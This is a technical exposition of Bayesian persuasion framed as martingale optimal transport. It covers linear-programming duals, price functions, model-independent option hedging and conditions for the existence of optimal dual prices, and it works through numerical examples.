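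The inner problem matters for other state-dependent payoffs. For V = xω², the martingale condition gives

E[xω²] = E[x³] + E[x Var(ω | x)].

The first term depends only on G, while the second depends on the coupling and is larger when high posterior means are paired with the most uncertain beliefs.

*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) splits persuasion with several receivers in a similar way. The sender first chooses the distribution of each receiver's beliefs in each state, and then how to correlate beliefs across receivers. The second stage is ordinary optimal transport because the first choice doesn't restrict the correlation. In the martingale version, the choice of G restricts the possible couplings, sometimes to just one.

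### The three-point example with G free

Let F again put probability 1/3 on each of −2, 0 and 2, with V = xω². This payoff can come from a simple market. An adviser earns a fee of 4 for selling the best product (ω = 2) or the worst (ω = −2), and nothing for selling the middle one. The client's outside option is uniform between −2 and 2, so the client buys with probability (x + 2)/4. The adviser's expected fee is then E[ω²(x + 2)]/4, which equals E[xω²]/4 + 4/3. The second term is the same under every signal, so the adviser should maximise E[xω²].

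With G fixed at half on −1 and half on 1, the best coupling gave 2/3. The table shows what other choices of G give.

| signal | G | E[xω²] |
|---|---|---|
| reveal everything | 1/3 on each of −2, 0 and 2 | 0 |
| reveal nothing | all on 0 | 0 |
| best coupling for −1 and 1 | 1/2 on each of −1 and 1 | 2/3 |
| reveal 2, pool −2 with 0 | 2/3 on −1, 1/3 on 2 | 4/3 |
| reveal −2, pool 0 with 2 | 1/3 on −2, 2/3 on 1 | −4/3 |

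In the fourth row, the message for state 2 gives 2 × 4 = 8 with probability 1/3. The pooled message has x = −1 and an average ω² of 2, so it gives −1 × 2 = −2 with probability 2/3. The total is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, and we will use a price function to show that no signal does better.

State 0 contributes nothing to the sender's payoff because ω² is 0. States −2 and 2 each contribute 4/3 times the average posterior mean that the sender induces in that state. Under full disclosure, these averages are −2 and 2, which cancel. Pooling −2 with 0 raises the average in state −2 to −1 and leaves the average in state 2 unchanged. In the adviser's case, pooling the middle product with the worst one raises the client's opinion of the worst one, and the adviser loses nothing because the middle product earns no fee. Under the best coupling for −1 and 1, the average in state −2 is even higher, at −1/2, but the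 average in state 2 falls to 1.

The G in the fourth row has only one coupling, so there is nothing to choose in the inner problem. Posterior mean 2 can come only from state 2 and uses up all of its mass, so the other states go to −1. Other distributions allow more than one coupling. Suppose the adviser tosses a coin, reveals nothing on heads, and uses the signal in the last row on tails. The expected payoff is −2/3, and G puts 1/6 on −2, 1/2 on 0 and 1/3 on 1. Another coupling with the same G reaches x = 1 by pooling states −2 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 3. At x = 1, ω² is then always 4 instead of averaging 2, which raises the expected payoff to 0.

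With state-dependent payoffs, T is concave in G but need not be linear, because mixing two signals mixes their payoffs and can also make better couplings available. When the payoff is v(x), T is an average and therefore linear, so some optimal G is an extreme point of the feasible set. That argument no longer applies to G when payoffs depend on the state.

### The linear programme

Suppose there are n states and the sender can use k posterior means x₁, …, x_k. The unknowns are the kn numbers π(x, ω), and the programme is

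maximise Σ π(x, ω) V(x, ω), subject to

Σₓ π(x, ω) = F(ω) for each of the n states,

Σ_ω π(x, ω)(ω − x) = 0 for each of the k posterior means,

π(x, ω) ≥ 0.

That makes n + k equations, the same number as in ordinary transport between k worker types and n job types, because k mean conditions replace the k row totals. Martingale transport with G fixed has both the mean conditions and the row totals, so it has n + 2k equations, though not all are independent.

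In the example with posterior means −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, there are 15 unknowns and 8 equations. The equation for x = −1, for instance, is

−π(−1, −2) + π(−1, 0) + 3π(−1, 2) = 0.

The solution has only three positive entries, each equal to 1/3, at (−1, −2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive entries than equations, so when the table is large there is always an optimal signal for which most entries are zero.

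The list of allowed means affects the payoff. If the sender could use only −2, 0 and 2, the payoff would always be 0, because the sender could pool state −2 only at x = 0, with an equal mass of state 2, and the payoffs from what remained of the two states would cancel. For a receiver with a continuous choice, a fine grid is therefore safer than a grid made of the states themselves.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's programme over actions and states has the same form, but its constraints are inequalities. Convicting is optimal for the judge whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so the constraint on the "convict" row requires only that guilt be at least as likely as innocence. When the receiver's best action is the posterior mean, each action is optimal for exactly one mean, so the constraint becomes an equation. For receivers whose best action is another function of their beliefs, Kolotilin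 and his co-authors replace ω − x with the receiver's marginal gain from a higher action.

### Using the whole posterior

If the sender's payoff depends on more than the posterior mean, we can use the same construction after replacing each state ω with a list of n numbers that has a 1 in the position of ω and 0 everywhere else. The average of these lists under a posterior β is the list of β's probabilities, so the posterior mean is now β itself. For three states, the lists are the corners of the triangle of beliefs, and each posterior is a point in the triangle.

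The problem is now to choose a joint distribution of β and ω such that ω has distribution F and the distribution of ω given β is β. Signals correspond to couplings as before, and the payoff can be any V(β, ω). But the inner problem is now always trivial, because β already gives the probability of every state, so each distribution τ of posteriors has only one coupling with F. The payoff from β is the average of V(β, ω) under β, which is the w(β) of the concave closure.

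The convex-order condition also reduces to Bayes plausibility, the requirement that τ have the right mean. The true state is always a corner of the triangle, and a distribution on the corners is more spread out than any other distribution on the triangle with the same mean. So τ is below the distribution of corners in convex order whenever the two means match. Bayes plausibility is then the only constraint, and the sender's problem is Kamenica and Gentzkow's original one. The earlier version had a choice of coupling because different beliefs can have the same mean.

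Using the whole posterior makes the programme much larger. With ten states, a grid that allows only probabilities in multiples of one tenth already has 92,378 beliefs. If the payoff depends only on the posterior mean, a grid of 100 means gives a programme with 1,000 unknowns and 110 equations. A problem whose payoff depends on two or three averages is intermediate in size, since each posterior mean then needs one equation per average.

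Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret the belief version as a production problem. The states are resources, and the prior is the producer's stock of them. Each posterior β is a process that uses resources in the proportions β and earns w(β) per unit. The producer must use up the stock exactly. In the three-point example, the producer starts with 1/3 of each resource. The producer earns the most by running one process that uses resources −2 and 0 in equal parts, at level 2/3 and an income of −2 per unit, and another that uses only resource 2, at level 1/3 and an income of 8 per unit. The producer accepts a loss on the first process because resource −2 would lose 8 per unit if used alone.

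## What does the dual problem say, and how does it prove a signal optimal?

In the three-point example, the signal that reveals state 2 and pools −2 with 0 earns the sender 4/3, so the best payoff is at least 4/3. To show that it is no higher, we need an upper bound that holds for every signal. Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme that supplies such bounds. The dual has one unknown for each equation of the original programme and one inequality for each of the original unknowns.

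Matching workers with jobs is the simplest case. Suppose we choose a wage φ(x) for each type of worker and a profit p(ω) for each type of job so that φ(x) + p(ω) ≥ r(x, ω) for every pair, where r(x, ω) is the pair's output. Total output then cannot exceed the sum of all wages and profits, however we match workers with jobs. The dual problem is to make that sum as small as possible.

### Hedging with options at two dates

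Martingale transport has one more equation for each x, Σ_ω π(x, ω)(ω − x) = 0, so its dual has one more unknown for each x, which we call h(x). The dual problem is to

minimise E[φ(x)] + E[p(ω)], subject to φ(x) + p(ω) + h(x)(ω − x) ≥ V(x, ω) for every x and ω,

where x has distribution G and ω has distribution F. In *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line*, Beiglböck and colleagues explain the extra term by noting that E[ω | x] = x amounts to E[h(x)(ω − x)] = 0 for every function h. So h helps to satisfy the inequality and adds nothing to the cost.

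In the option market, a trader can buy everything on the left-hand side. The terms φ(x) and p(ω) are the payoffs of two packages of options, the first expiring at the earlier date and the second at the later date. The term h(x)(ω − x) is the profit from buying h(x) shares at the earlier price x and selling them at the later price ω. The trader borrows the money for the shares at zero interest, so this trade costs nothing upfront. The dual problem is to find the cheapest combination of options and one share trade that pays at least as much as the contract, whatever happens to the price. In *Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices*, Beiglböck and colleagues call such a strategy semi-static, because the trader adjusts only the number of shares and holds the options unchanged.

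The asset in the earlier example costs 10 today, will cost 9 or 11 next month, and 8, 10 or 12 the month after. The contract that pays 1 if the price goes to 9 and then to 12 is worth at most 1/12, as the following hedge proves. The trader buys half a call with strike 10 that expires at the later date. It pays 1 if the asset ends at 12 and nothing otherwise, so it costs 1/3. The trader also sells a quarter of a call with strike 9 that expires at the earlier date, for 1/4. If the earlier price is 9, the trader owes nothing and makes no trade. If it is 11, the trader owes 1/2 and sells half a share short, which means borrowing it, selling it at 11 and buying it back later. The strategy costs 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The table compares its payoff with the contract's.

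| | ends at 8 | ends at 10 | ends at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract, after 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hedge, after 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| contract, after 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hedge, after 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hedge never pays less than the contract. If someone offered more than 1/12 for the contract, the trader could sell it, buy the hedge and keep the difference without risk.

Beiglböck and colleagues solved this kind of dual using real prices from 2 February 2012 for calls on the DAX, the German share index, at 18 strikes. They looked for the cheapest hedges of options whose payoff depends on how far the index moves between one year and one and a half years ahead. They found that call prices only weakly constrain the value of these options, and concluded that banks should not price them with models fitted only to calls.

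### Without the earlier options

In persuasion, the sender chooses G, so E[φ(x)] is not fixed. A bound that holds for every signal must allow for the worst case, in which x always falls where φ is highest. We can therefore raise φ to its highest value everywhere, which preserves the inequality, and add that constant to p. This removes φ from the problem. The linear programme gives the same result, because the unknowns φ(x) come from the equations for the row totals, and persuasion has no such equations.

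With q = −h, the dual of the persuasion problem is to

minimise E[p(ω)], subject to p(ω) ≥ V(x, ω) + q(x)(ω − x) for every x and ω.

Kolotilin and colleagues interpret this as the hedging problem of a trader who can buy only options that expire at the later date. The trader buys a package that pays p(ω) and plans to sell q(x) shares at the earlier date if the price is x.

For the contract that pays 1 if the price goes to 9 and then to 12, the bound rose from 1/12 to 1/9 when we freed G. To hedge the contract at the new bound, the trader buys a sixth of a put with strike 10. A put is an option that pays the amount by which the price ends below the strike, so this position pays 1/3 if the asset ends at 8. That happens with probability 1/3, so the position costs 1/9. If the earlier price is 9, the trader also buys a third of a share. If the asset then ends at 12, the share trade earns 1, which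 is what the contract pays. If it ends at 8, the share trade loses 1/3, and the put covers the loss. If it ends at 10, the trader gains 1/3. At any other earlier price, the contract pays nothing and the trader holds only the put. In the notation of the dual, p is 1/3 at 8 and 0 at 10 and 12, and q(9) = −1/3.

Kolotilin and colleagues also interpret q using a market for schools. A student of ability ω who attends a school with average ability x values the education at V(x, ω), and the school charges tuition of q(x)(x − ω). If q(x) is positive, students below the school's average pay and students above it receive a subsidy, because they raise the average for everyone else. The charges and subsidies cancel because the students' average ability is x. A student's net benefit is V(x, ω) + q(x)(ω − x), which is the right-hand side of the dual constraint, and p(ω) is the student's net benefit at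 the best available school.

### Weak duality and the contact set

Take any feasible π and any p and q that satisfy the dual constraint. Under π, the state has distribution F, so E[p(ω)] is the same for every signal. Then

E[p(ω)] ≥ E[V(x, ω) + q(x)(ω − x)]

= E[V(x, ω)] + E[q(x)(E[ω | x] − x)]

= E[V(x, ω)].

The first line averages the dual constraint, the second takes the expectation of ω given x, and the third uses the martingale condition. The average price under the prior is therefore an upper bound on the payoff of every signal, a result called weak duality. If a signal's payoff equals the average price, then that signal is optimal, and no other prices that satisfy the dual constraint give a smaller upper bound.

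Only the first line contains an inequality. The gap between its two sides is the average of the slack, p(ω) − V(x, ω) − q(x)(ω − x), which is never negative, so the gap is zero exactly when the signal uses only pairs (x, ω) with zero slack. These pairs form the contact set. If the prices are optimal, every optimal signal uses only pairs in the contact set, a condition called complementary slackness. Optimal prices may not exist when there are infinitely many states.

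In the first hedge above, the slack is positive only if the price goes from 11 to 8. The most expensive coupling (t = 1/6) gives that move probability zero, so under that coupling the hedge always pays exactly what the contract pays. Beiglböck and colleagues call this perfect replication.

The contact set also gives a method for finding prices. We guess the best coupling, set the slack to zero at every pair it uses, solve for the prices, and check that the slack is nonnegative everywhere else. Beiglböck and colleagues use this method to find the lowest value of a forward-starting straddle. Measured from today's price, the earlier price x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the later price ranges from −2 to 2. They guess that the price stays at x with probability 2/3 and otherwise jumps to −(3 + x)/2 or (3 − x)/2. Because they want a lower bound, the hedge must pay at most as much as the straddle.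 They solve for a hedge whose payoff equals the straddle's at all three points and is tangent to it at the two jump destinations. This hedge holds −2x/3 shares. The straddle's expected payoff and the cost of the hedge both equal 1/3, which confirms the guess.

### Prices that cover every posterior

Dworczak and Kolotilin state a dual that applies even if the sender's payoff depends on the whole posterior. As before, w(β) is the sender's expected payoff at posterior β. The problem is to

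minimise Σ F(ω) p(ω), subject to Σ β(ω) p(ω) ≥ w(β) for every posterior β.

The prices must cover the payoff of every belief, including beliefs the sender would never want to induce. To prove weak duality, we average this constraint over any distribution τ of posteriors. Since the posteriors average to F, the left-hand side becomes Σ F(ω) p(ω).

Dworczak and Kolotilin explain the dual problem by extending their production story, in which states are resources and posteriors are processes that use them. A wholesaler offers to buy the producer's whole stock at a price p(ω) per unit of resource ω. The producer is willing to sell everything if no process earns more than the wholesaler would pay for the resources it uses. The wholesaler looks for the cheapest offer that meets this condition. At that offer, every process the producer would run earns exactly the price of its resources.

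For the prosecutor, the resources are innocent and guilty defendants, and the best prices are 0 and 2. The price of a posterior β is therefore 2β, which is at least 1 whenever the judge convicts. The average price is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which equals the conviction rate under the prosecutor's test. A guilty defendant is worth 2 because each one lets the prosecutor convict one innocent defendant as well. The price 2β equals the prosecutor's payoff only at posteriors 0 and 0.5, so an optimal test induces only those two posteriors.

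In the graph of w, these prices are the line 2β from the concave closure, and the price of a state is the line's height where the judge is certain of that state. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that optimal prices always give a flat surface that touches the concave closure at the prior and never falls below it. Prices therefore measure how the sender's best payoff responds to small changes in the prior. If the share of guilty defendants rose from 0.30 to 0.31, the conviction rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.62.

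When the receiver cares only about the mean, this dual and the one with q have the same solutions for p. For one direction, suppose p and q satisfy p(ω) ≥ V(x, ω) + q(x)(ω − x). If we average this inequality under a posterior β with mean x, the q term vanishes, so the average of p under β is at least w(β).

Conversely, suppose that p covers every posterior. For any fixed x, the function p(ω) − V(x, ω) has a nonnegative average under every belief with mean x, so no segment joining two points of its graph passes below zero at x. We can therefore draw a straight line that is zero at x and never rises above the graph, and its slope is q(x). This argument is complete when there are finitely many states. Kolotilin and colleagues prove the result for a continuum of states and smooth payoffs, and also for receivers whose best action is a function of their beliefs other than the mean.

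### Proving that 4/3 is the best payoff

In the three-point example, the state is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability and V = xω². The signal that reveals 2 and pools −2 with 0 uses the pairs (2, 2), (−1, −2) and (−1, 0). Setting the slack to zero at each pair gives

p(2) = 8, p(−2) = −4 − q(−1), p(0) = q(−1).

These prices average 4/3 for any q(−1), because q(−1) cancels. But most values of q(−1) violate the inequality somewhere else. Suppose the sender pools −2 and 0 in other proportions, with −2 making up a share a of the pool. Then x = −2a and the average of ω² is 4a, so the payoff is −8a². The pool's average price, a p(−2) + (1 − a) p(0), is a straight line in a. This line equals the payoff at a = 1/2 and can never be below it, so it must be tangent to −8a² there. The slope of −8a² at 1/2 is −8, so p(−2) − p(0) = −8 and q(−1) = 2.

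A general formula from Kolotilin and colleagues gives the same number. For smooth payoffs, q(x) is the average rate at which V rises with x, taken over the states that an optimal signal pools at x. Here that rate is ω², which averages 2 when the states −2 and 0 are equally likely.

The prices are therefore p(−2) = −6, p(0) = 2 and p(2) = 8. To show that they satisfy the dual constraint, we need a slope q(x) for every posterior mean x between −2 and 2. We can use q(x) = 4 + 2x when x is negative and 4 otherwise. The table gives the slack, p(ω) − xω² − q(x)(ω − x).

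| | ω = −2 | ω = 0 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 2(x + 1)² | 2(x + 1)² | 2x² − 4x |
| x ≥ 0 | 2 | 2 + 4x | 0 |

No entry is negative, so no signal earns more than (−6 + 2 + 8)/3 = 4/3. In the adviser's problem, the expected fee is E[xω²]/4 + 4/3, so no way of informing clients earns more than 5/3 per client.

The table also shows that the optimal signal is unique. For negative x, the slack is zero only at x = −1 and only for states −2 and 0. For x ≥ 0, the slack is zero only for state 2, and a message that contains only state 2 has mean 2. So every optimal signal reveals state 2 and pools the other two states.

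In the production story, the wholesaler pays 8 for a unit of resource 2 and 2 for a unit of resource 0, and charges 6 to take away a unit of resource −2. Resource 0 earns nothing by itself, but it has a positive price because the producer can mix it with resource −2 to reduce the loss there. In terms of the adviser's fees, the prices are 1/2 for the worst product, 1/2 for the middling one and 4 for the best. So an extra middling product would raise total fees by about 1/2, even though the adviser never earns a fee from selling one.

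### Convex prices in mean persuasion

If the sender's payoff is v(x), the dual constraint becomes p(ω) ≥ v(x) + q(x)(ω − x). For each x, the right-hand side is a line in ω with slope q(x) that passes through (x, v(x)). At every state, p must be at least as high as all of these lines.

Let p̄(y) be the height of the highest line at y, for every y between the lowest and highest states. This function is convex because it is the highest of a set of straight lines. It is at least v(y) at every y because one of the lines passes through (y, v(y)). At the states, p̄ is at most p, so its average is at most p's average. We can therefore replace any p with a convex function that is at least v everywhere, without weakening the bound.

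Conversely, any convex p̄ that lies nowhere below v satisfies the dual constraint. At each x, draw a line that touches p̄ from below, and let q(x) be its slope. Then

p̄(ω) ≥ p̄(x) + q(x)(ω − x) ≥ v(x) + q(x)(ω − x).

So the dual of mean persuasion is to

minimise E[p̄(ω)] over convex functions p̄ with p̄(y) ≥ v(y) for every y.

Theorem 5 of Dworczak and Kolotilin makes this precise and connects two earlier lines of work. Kolotilin's 2018 paper treats the sender's choice as a joint distribution of x and ω, so its dual has a price function p for the prior and a multiplier q for the martingale condition. Dworczak and Martini's 2019 paper treats the choice as a distribution G of posterior means that is less spread out than the prior, and its dual has a single convex price function. Theorem 5 derives both from the general dual with prices on states. If the slope of v is bounded, any optimal prices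 on states extend to a convex function on all posterior means, with an accompanying function q. Conversely, if prices of either kind have an average equal to a signal's payoff, that signal is optimal, even when v is discontinuous. The theorem also covers vectors of means.

The wholesaler's prices are convex because the producer can mix resources before selling them. If only the mean matters, the producer can turn any mixture of resources into the same quantity of their average. If the wholesaler offered more for the average than for the ingredients, the producer would mix first and then sell, so the wholesaler would save nothing by offering less for the ingredients. A 2019 draft of Dworczak and Kolotilin's paper similarly defines the price of a mean as the lowest cost of a mixture of states that has that mean. The published version uses the highest-line construction, because with three or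 more moments the lowest-cost price can be discontinuous.

Weak duality now follows from convex order alone. For any feasible G,

E[v(x)] ≤ E[p̄(x)] ≤ E[p̄(ω)].

The first inequality holds because p̄ is at least v everywhere, and the second because p̄ is convex and G is below F in convex order. A signal is therefore optimal if p̄ equals v at every posterior mean the signal induces and is a straight line across every group of states the signal pools.

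The concave closure of v can overstate the sender's payoff. Its value at the prior mean is the height there of the lowest straight line that stays on or above v, but the dual allows every convex function that does so, and some of these have a lower average under the prior. Suppose the states are −1, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/3, and v(x) = x². The best straight line is constant at 1, so the closure gives 1. The convex function |x| is also at least x² on [−1, 1], and its average is 2/3, which is what full disclosure earns.

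### Proving that a cutoff is optimal

Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, and the receiver accepts the sender's proposal if the posterior mean is at least 2/3. The sender gets 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 otherwise. A natural signal pools all states from 1/3 to 1, whose mean is 2/3, and reveals the rest. The receiver then accepts with probability 2/3.

To find the prices, we use the two conditions for optimality. States below 1/3 earn nothing, so their price should be 0. Between 1/3 and 1, the price should be a straight line that reaches 1 at the posterior mean of 2/3. A line that starts from 0 at 1/3 and reaches 1 at 2/3 has slope 3, so

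p(ω) = max(0, 3ω − 1).

This function is convex and never negative, and it is at least 1 from 2/3 on, so it is never below v. Its average is the area of a triangle with base 2/3 and height 2, which is 2/3. This average price equals the probability of acceptance, so no signal does better. The payoff v jumps at 2/3, but this kind of proof does not need v to be continuous.

A state's price is the net number of acceptances it adds. A state of 1 exceeds the required average by 1/3, and a state of 1/3 falls short of it by the same amount. So a state of 1 allows two acceptances, its own and that of a state of 1/3, and its price is 2. A state of 1/2 falls short by 1/6, so accepting it uses half the surplus from a state of 1. The full surplus is enough to accept one state of 1/3, so the net gain is half an acceptance and the price is 1/2. Accepting a state of 1/3 adds one acceptance but uses surplus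 that could have supported another, so its price is 0.

The same calculation works for any threshold K between 1/2 and 1. The best signal pools everything above 2K − 1, and the price is 0 up to that cutoff, then rises in a straight line to 2 at ω = 1. For the buyer whose outside option is worth 0.7, K = 0.7, so the cutoff is 0.4 and the price above it is (ω − 0.4)/0.3. The average price is 0.6, so no signal can sell to more than 60 percent of customers.

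In the option market, the function max(0, 3ω − 1) is the payoff of three calls with strike 1/3. Consider a contract that pays 1 if the asset's earlier price is at least 2/3. A trader who has sold the contract can buy the three calls for 2/3 in total and short three shares if the earlier price is at least 2/3. If that price is exactly 2/3 and the asset ends above 1/3, the calls and the short sale together pay 3ω − 1 + 3(2/3 − ω) = 1. If the asset ends below 1/3, the calls expire worthless, but the short sale alone pays more than 1.

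The prices also show which signals are optimal. They equal the payoff only at posterior means up to 1/3 and at 2/3. The sender can reveal the states below 1/3 or pool some or all of them, because this doesn't affect the receiver's action. But every optimal signal pools all the states above 1/3 at a mean of 2/3. No optimal signal mixes states from the two sides of 1/3, because the price function bends there and the average price of the mixed states would be strictly higher than the price of their mean.

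## When do optimal prices exist?

In every example so far, some price function gave an upper bound that a signal or coupling reached or could approach. For a finite linear programme with a finite optimal value, prices that give the lowest bound always exist. With a continuum of states, three things can go wrong separately. The infimum of the price bounds may be strictly greater than the supremum of the payoffs from signals, which is called a duality gap. There may be no best signal, only signals whose payoffs approach the supremum. There may also be no optimal price function, only price functions whose bounds approach the infimum.

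If the judge acquits at exactly 0.5, only the best signal is missing, because the prices 0 and 2 still give the bound 0.6.

Optimal prices can fail to exist even when there is an optimal signal and no duality gap. Suppose a water company wants a permit from a regulator who grants it only if the expected level of contamination is zero. The level is uniform between 0 and 1, and the company gets 1 for a permit, so its payoff at expected level x is v(0) = 1 and v(x) = 0 for every other x. Since the level is exactly zero with probability zero, every signal earns 0. The price function p(ω) = max(0, 1 − nω) is convex and never below v, so its average, 1/(2n), is an upper bound on what the company can earn. This bound falls towards 0 as n grows, so there is no gap. But a continuous price function must be at least 1 at ω = 0 and can't be negative anywhere, so it is positive on an interval of states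 and its average is above 0.

The company's best payoff can still be computed when optimal prices do not exist, but it is harder to reason about the signals that achieve it. If optimal prices exist, every optimal signal uses only pairs in the contact set. If the best available prices give a bound that is ε too high, an optimal signal has an average slack of ε, so it may still use pairs with a large slack, provided it does so rarely. Someone who guesses the right signal also cannot confirm it by solving for optimal prices, because there are none.

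### Martingale transport with both marginals fixed

For martingale transport, Beiglböck and colleagues prove in *Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices* that there is no gap and that a best coupling exists. For the highest value of a contract, they assume that the payoff V is upper semicontinuous, which means that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and that it is at most K(1 + |x| + |ω|) for some constant K. They also show that, even if no cheapest hedge exists, a trader can hedge the contract at a cost within any ε > 0 of the bound, using cash, shares, finitely many calls for each date and a bounded, continuous rule for trading shares between dates.

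*Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line* gives an example of a contract with no cheapest hedge. Both prices are measured relative to today's price, and G and F are both spread over the whole of (−1, 1), with two irreducible intervals, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The contract pays √(|x|ω) if the earlier price x is below 0 and the later price ω is above 0, and nothing otherwise. No martingale coupling moves mass across 0, so the contract is worth 0.

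The integrals of F and G are equal at 0, so calls with strike 0 cost the same at both dates. The trader can buy K later calls and sell K earlier ones at no net cost. If the earlier price is above 0, the trader also shorts K shares, and the position never loses money. If the price starts at x < 0 and ends at ω > 0, the position pays Kω. This is less than √(|x|ω) when ω is small, but by at most |x|/(4K), so adding 1/(4K) in cash completes the hedge. The hedge costs 0.01 when K = 25, and less when K is larger.

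But no hedge costs exactly 0. Such a hedge would have to pay 0 on almost every pair inside each interval, so p would have to be a straight line on each side of 0. The two lines must meet at 0, or the hedge would pay a negative amount on some small move across 0. If their slopes differ by K, the hedge pays Kω when the price crosses upwards. It covers the contract only if K ≥ √(|x|/ω) for every ω > 0, which is impossible for finite K because the right side grows without bound as ω approaches 0.

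Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi expect that no optimal prices exist whenever two intervals touch, the marginals are spread over infinitely many points, and the reward is not Lipschitz where the intervals meet. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a constant L times the change in its argument. The square root is not Lipschitz at 0, where its slope is infinite.

A Lipschitz reward limits how sharply p has to bend at any one barrier, but infinitely many bends can still add up. The counterexample in *Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices* uses the forward-starting straddle, |x − ω|, with F uniform between 0 and 2. It divides this interval into blocks of length 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which together reach π²/6 (about 1.645), and a last block from there to 2. G puts the mass of each block at its midpoint. The gap closes at every block's edge, so the only martingale coupling spreads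 the mass at each midpoint over its own block.

If an optimal hedge existed, it would pay exactly what the straddle pays within each block. On block n, p would then be |ω − x| plus a straight line of some slope sₙ, where x is the midpoint. The slope of p would be sₙ + 1 on the right half of the block and sₙ₊₁ − 1 on the left half of the next one. The hedge must also cover a move from x into the next block, so the slope of p cannot fall at the edge, and sₙ₊₁ is at least sₙ + 2. Since p rises by sₙ/n² across block n, its total rise is at least 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) plus a finite constant, which makes it infinite. So p would have to be infinite on the last block, where F puts almost 18 percent of its mass.

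Beiglböck and his co-authors call this example rather artificial, and smoother rewards avoid the problem. In *Dual attainment for the martingale transport problem*, Beiglböck, Lim and Obłój (2017) prove that optimal prices exist if F has bounded support and V has a continuous second derivative in ω. Subtracting a large enough multiple of ω² then makes V concave in ω and only shifts p. With V concave, the prices for each interval can be tilted by a straight line so that hedging one interval places no extra constraint on p in the others, and the separate solutions fit together.

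They also show that optimal prices may not exist when the reward is slightly less smooth. For the reward |x − ω|^r with 1 < r < 2, a version of the block example has no optimal prices. When r = 2, optimal prices are p(ω) = ω², φ(x) = −x² and h(x) = −2x, and the hedge pays ω² − x² − 2x(ω − x) = (ω − x)², which is the reward.

### Gaps, and a weaker dual that closes them

If the reward is not upper semicontinuous, the gap itself can open. In another example from *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line*, G and F are both uniform between 0 and 1, and a contract pays 1 if the price changes at all. The only martingale coupling leaves every price where it is, so the contract is worth 0. A hedge must satisfy

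φ(x) + p(ω) + h(x)(ω − x) ≥ 1 whenever ω ≠ x.

If p is continuous, letting ω approach x gives φ(x) + p(x) ≥ 1, so the hedge costs at least 1. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi extend the argument to every measurable p, since such a function is continuous when restricted to a set that contains all but an arbitrarily small part of the interval. Holding 1 in cash is therefore an optimal hedge. A best coupling also exists, but it gives 0.

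The hedge is expensive because it covers price changes that no martingale coupling allows. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi therefore use a quasi-sure dual, which requires the dual inequality to hold only outside sets of pairs that have probability zero under every martingale coupling. On the line, this means the inequality must hold for pairs within each irreducible interval and for pairs with x = ω elsewhere, except on sets of values that have probability zero under G or F. In the example, only the pairs with x = ω are left, and an empty portfolio is a valid hedge. It also hedges the contract that pays √(|x|ω), since that contract pays only when the price crosses the barrier at 0. With this change, they prove that there is no duality gap for any nonnegative measurable reward, and that optimal prices exist whenever the bound is finite.

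Their theorem also needs a different way to add up the hedge's cost. Let x be a positive integer, with probabilities that fall so slowly that E[x²] is infinite, and let ω be x − 1, x or x + 1 with equal probability. A contract that pays 1 if the price changes is worth 2/3 under this coupling. The hedge that pays (ω − x)² is optimal, because on whole numbers it always pays at least as much as the contract, and exactly as much for moves of at most 1. But its two option packages cost E[ω²] and −E[x²], which are both infinite, so they can't be added. Every optimal hedge for this contract has the same problem. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi define the cost of the two packages jointly, which gives 2/3.

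The reward also needs some lower bound. Let G be uniform between 0 and 1, and let F be an equal mixture of G shifted up by δ and G shifted down by δ. Suppose the reward is 0 for moves smaller than δ, −1 for moves of exactly δ and minus infinity for larger ones. Every martingale coupling has an average squared move of δ², the difference between the two variances. A coupling with a finite average reward has no moves larger than δ, so all its moves must be exactly δ and its reward is −1. The hedge must be worth at least 0 on moves slightly shorter than δ, so it costs at least 0. The gap between the hedge's cost and the best reward is therefore 1, even in the quasi-sure version.

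A trader's quasi-sure hedge may fail if the price crosses a barrier that call prices imply it won't cross, whereas a hedge that satisfies the inequality everywhere pays enough whatever the price does. For this reason, Beiglböck, Lim and Obłój find the quasi-sure dual "not entirely satisfying" and look for rewards that have optimal hedges satisfying the inequality everywhere. Their results are for one dimension. In several dimensions, they note, the methods of Ghoussoub, Kim and Lim would describe the shape of optimal couplings, but only if optimal prices exist.

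### Persuasion, where the sender chooses G

In persuasion, a best signal exists if the payoff is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that the same conditions rule out a duality gap. The states can form any compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded set in any finite number of dimensions.

The proof first treats Lipschitz payoffs and then approximates the others from above. In the permit example, the payoffs vₙ(x) = max(0, 1 − nx) are Lipschitz and fall towards v as n grows. Each is convex, so full disclosure is best and earns 1/(2n), and vₙ is the optimal price function. Prices that cover vₙ also cover v, so the bound for v is at most 1/(2n) for every n. In general, the set of feasible signals is compact, so the best signals for the approximating payoffs have a limit, and that limit earns as much under the original payoff as the bounds allow.

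Optimal prices exist only if they define a flat surface that lies on or above the concave closure and touches it at the prior. Such a surface can fail to exist even when the concave closure is continuous. For example, √x on [0, 1] is concave and continuous, but only a vertical line could touch it from above at x = 0, and no finite prices define a vertical line.

With finitely many states, a prior that gives every state positive probability is never at an edge like this, because we can raise or lower each probability a little. With a continuum of states, every prior is at an edge, because for any ε > 0 some set of states has probability below ε, and subtracting ε would make that probability negative.

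Dworczak and Kolotilin's condition is that the best payoff has bounded steepness at the prior. Let U(F) be the best payoff at prior F, and let d(F, F′) be the least cost of turning F into another prior F′ when moving probability costs its amount times the distance. Bounded steepness means that, for some constant L,

U(F′) − U(F) ≤ L d(F, F′) for every prior F′.

They prove that an optimal price function, which they require to be Lipschitz, exists exactly when this condition holds. To see one direction, suppose p is optimal at F and its slope is at most L. Then U(F) equals the average of p under F, and U(F′) is at most the average of p under F′. These averages differ by at most L d(F, F′), so U(F′) exceeds U(F) by at most that amount. The other direction uses a duality theorem that David Gale published in 1967.

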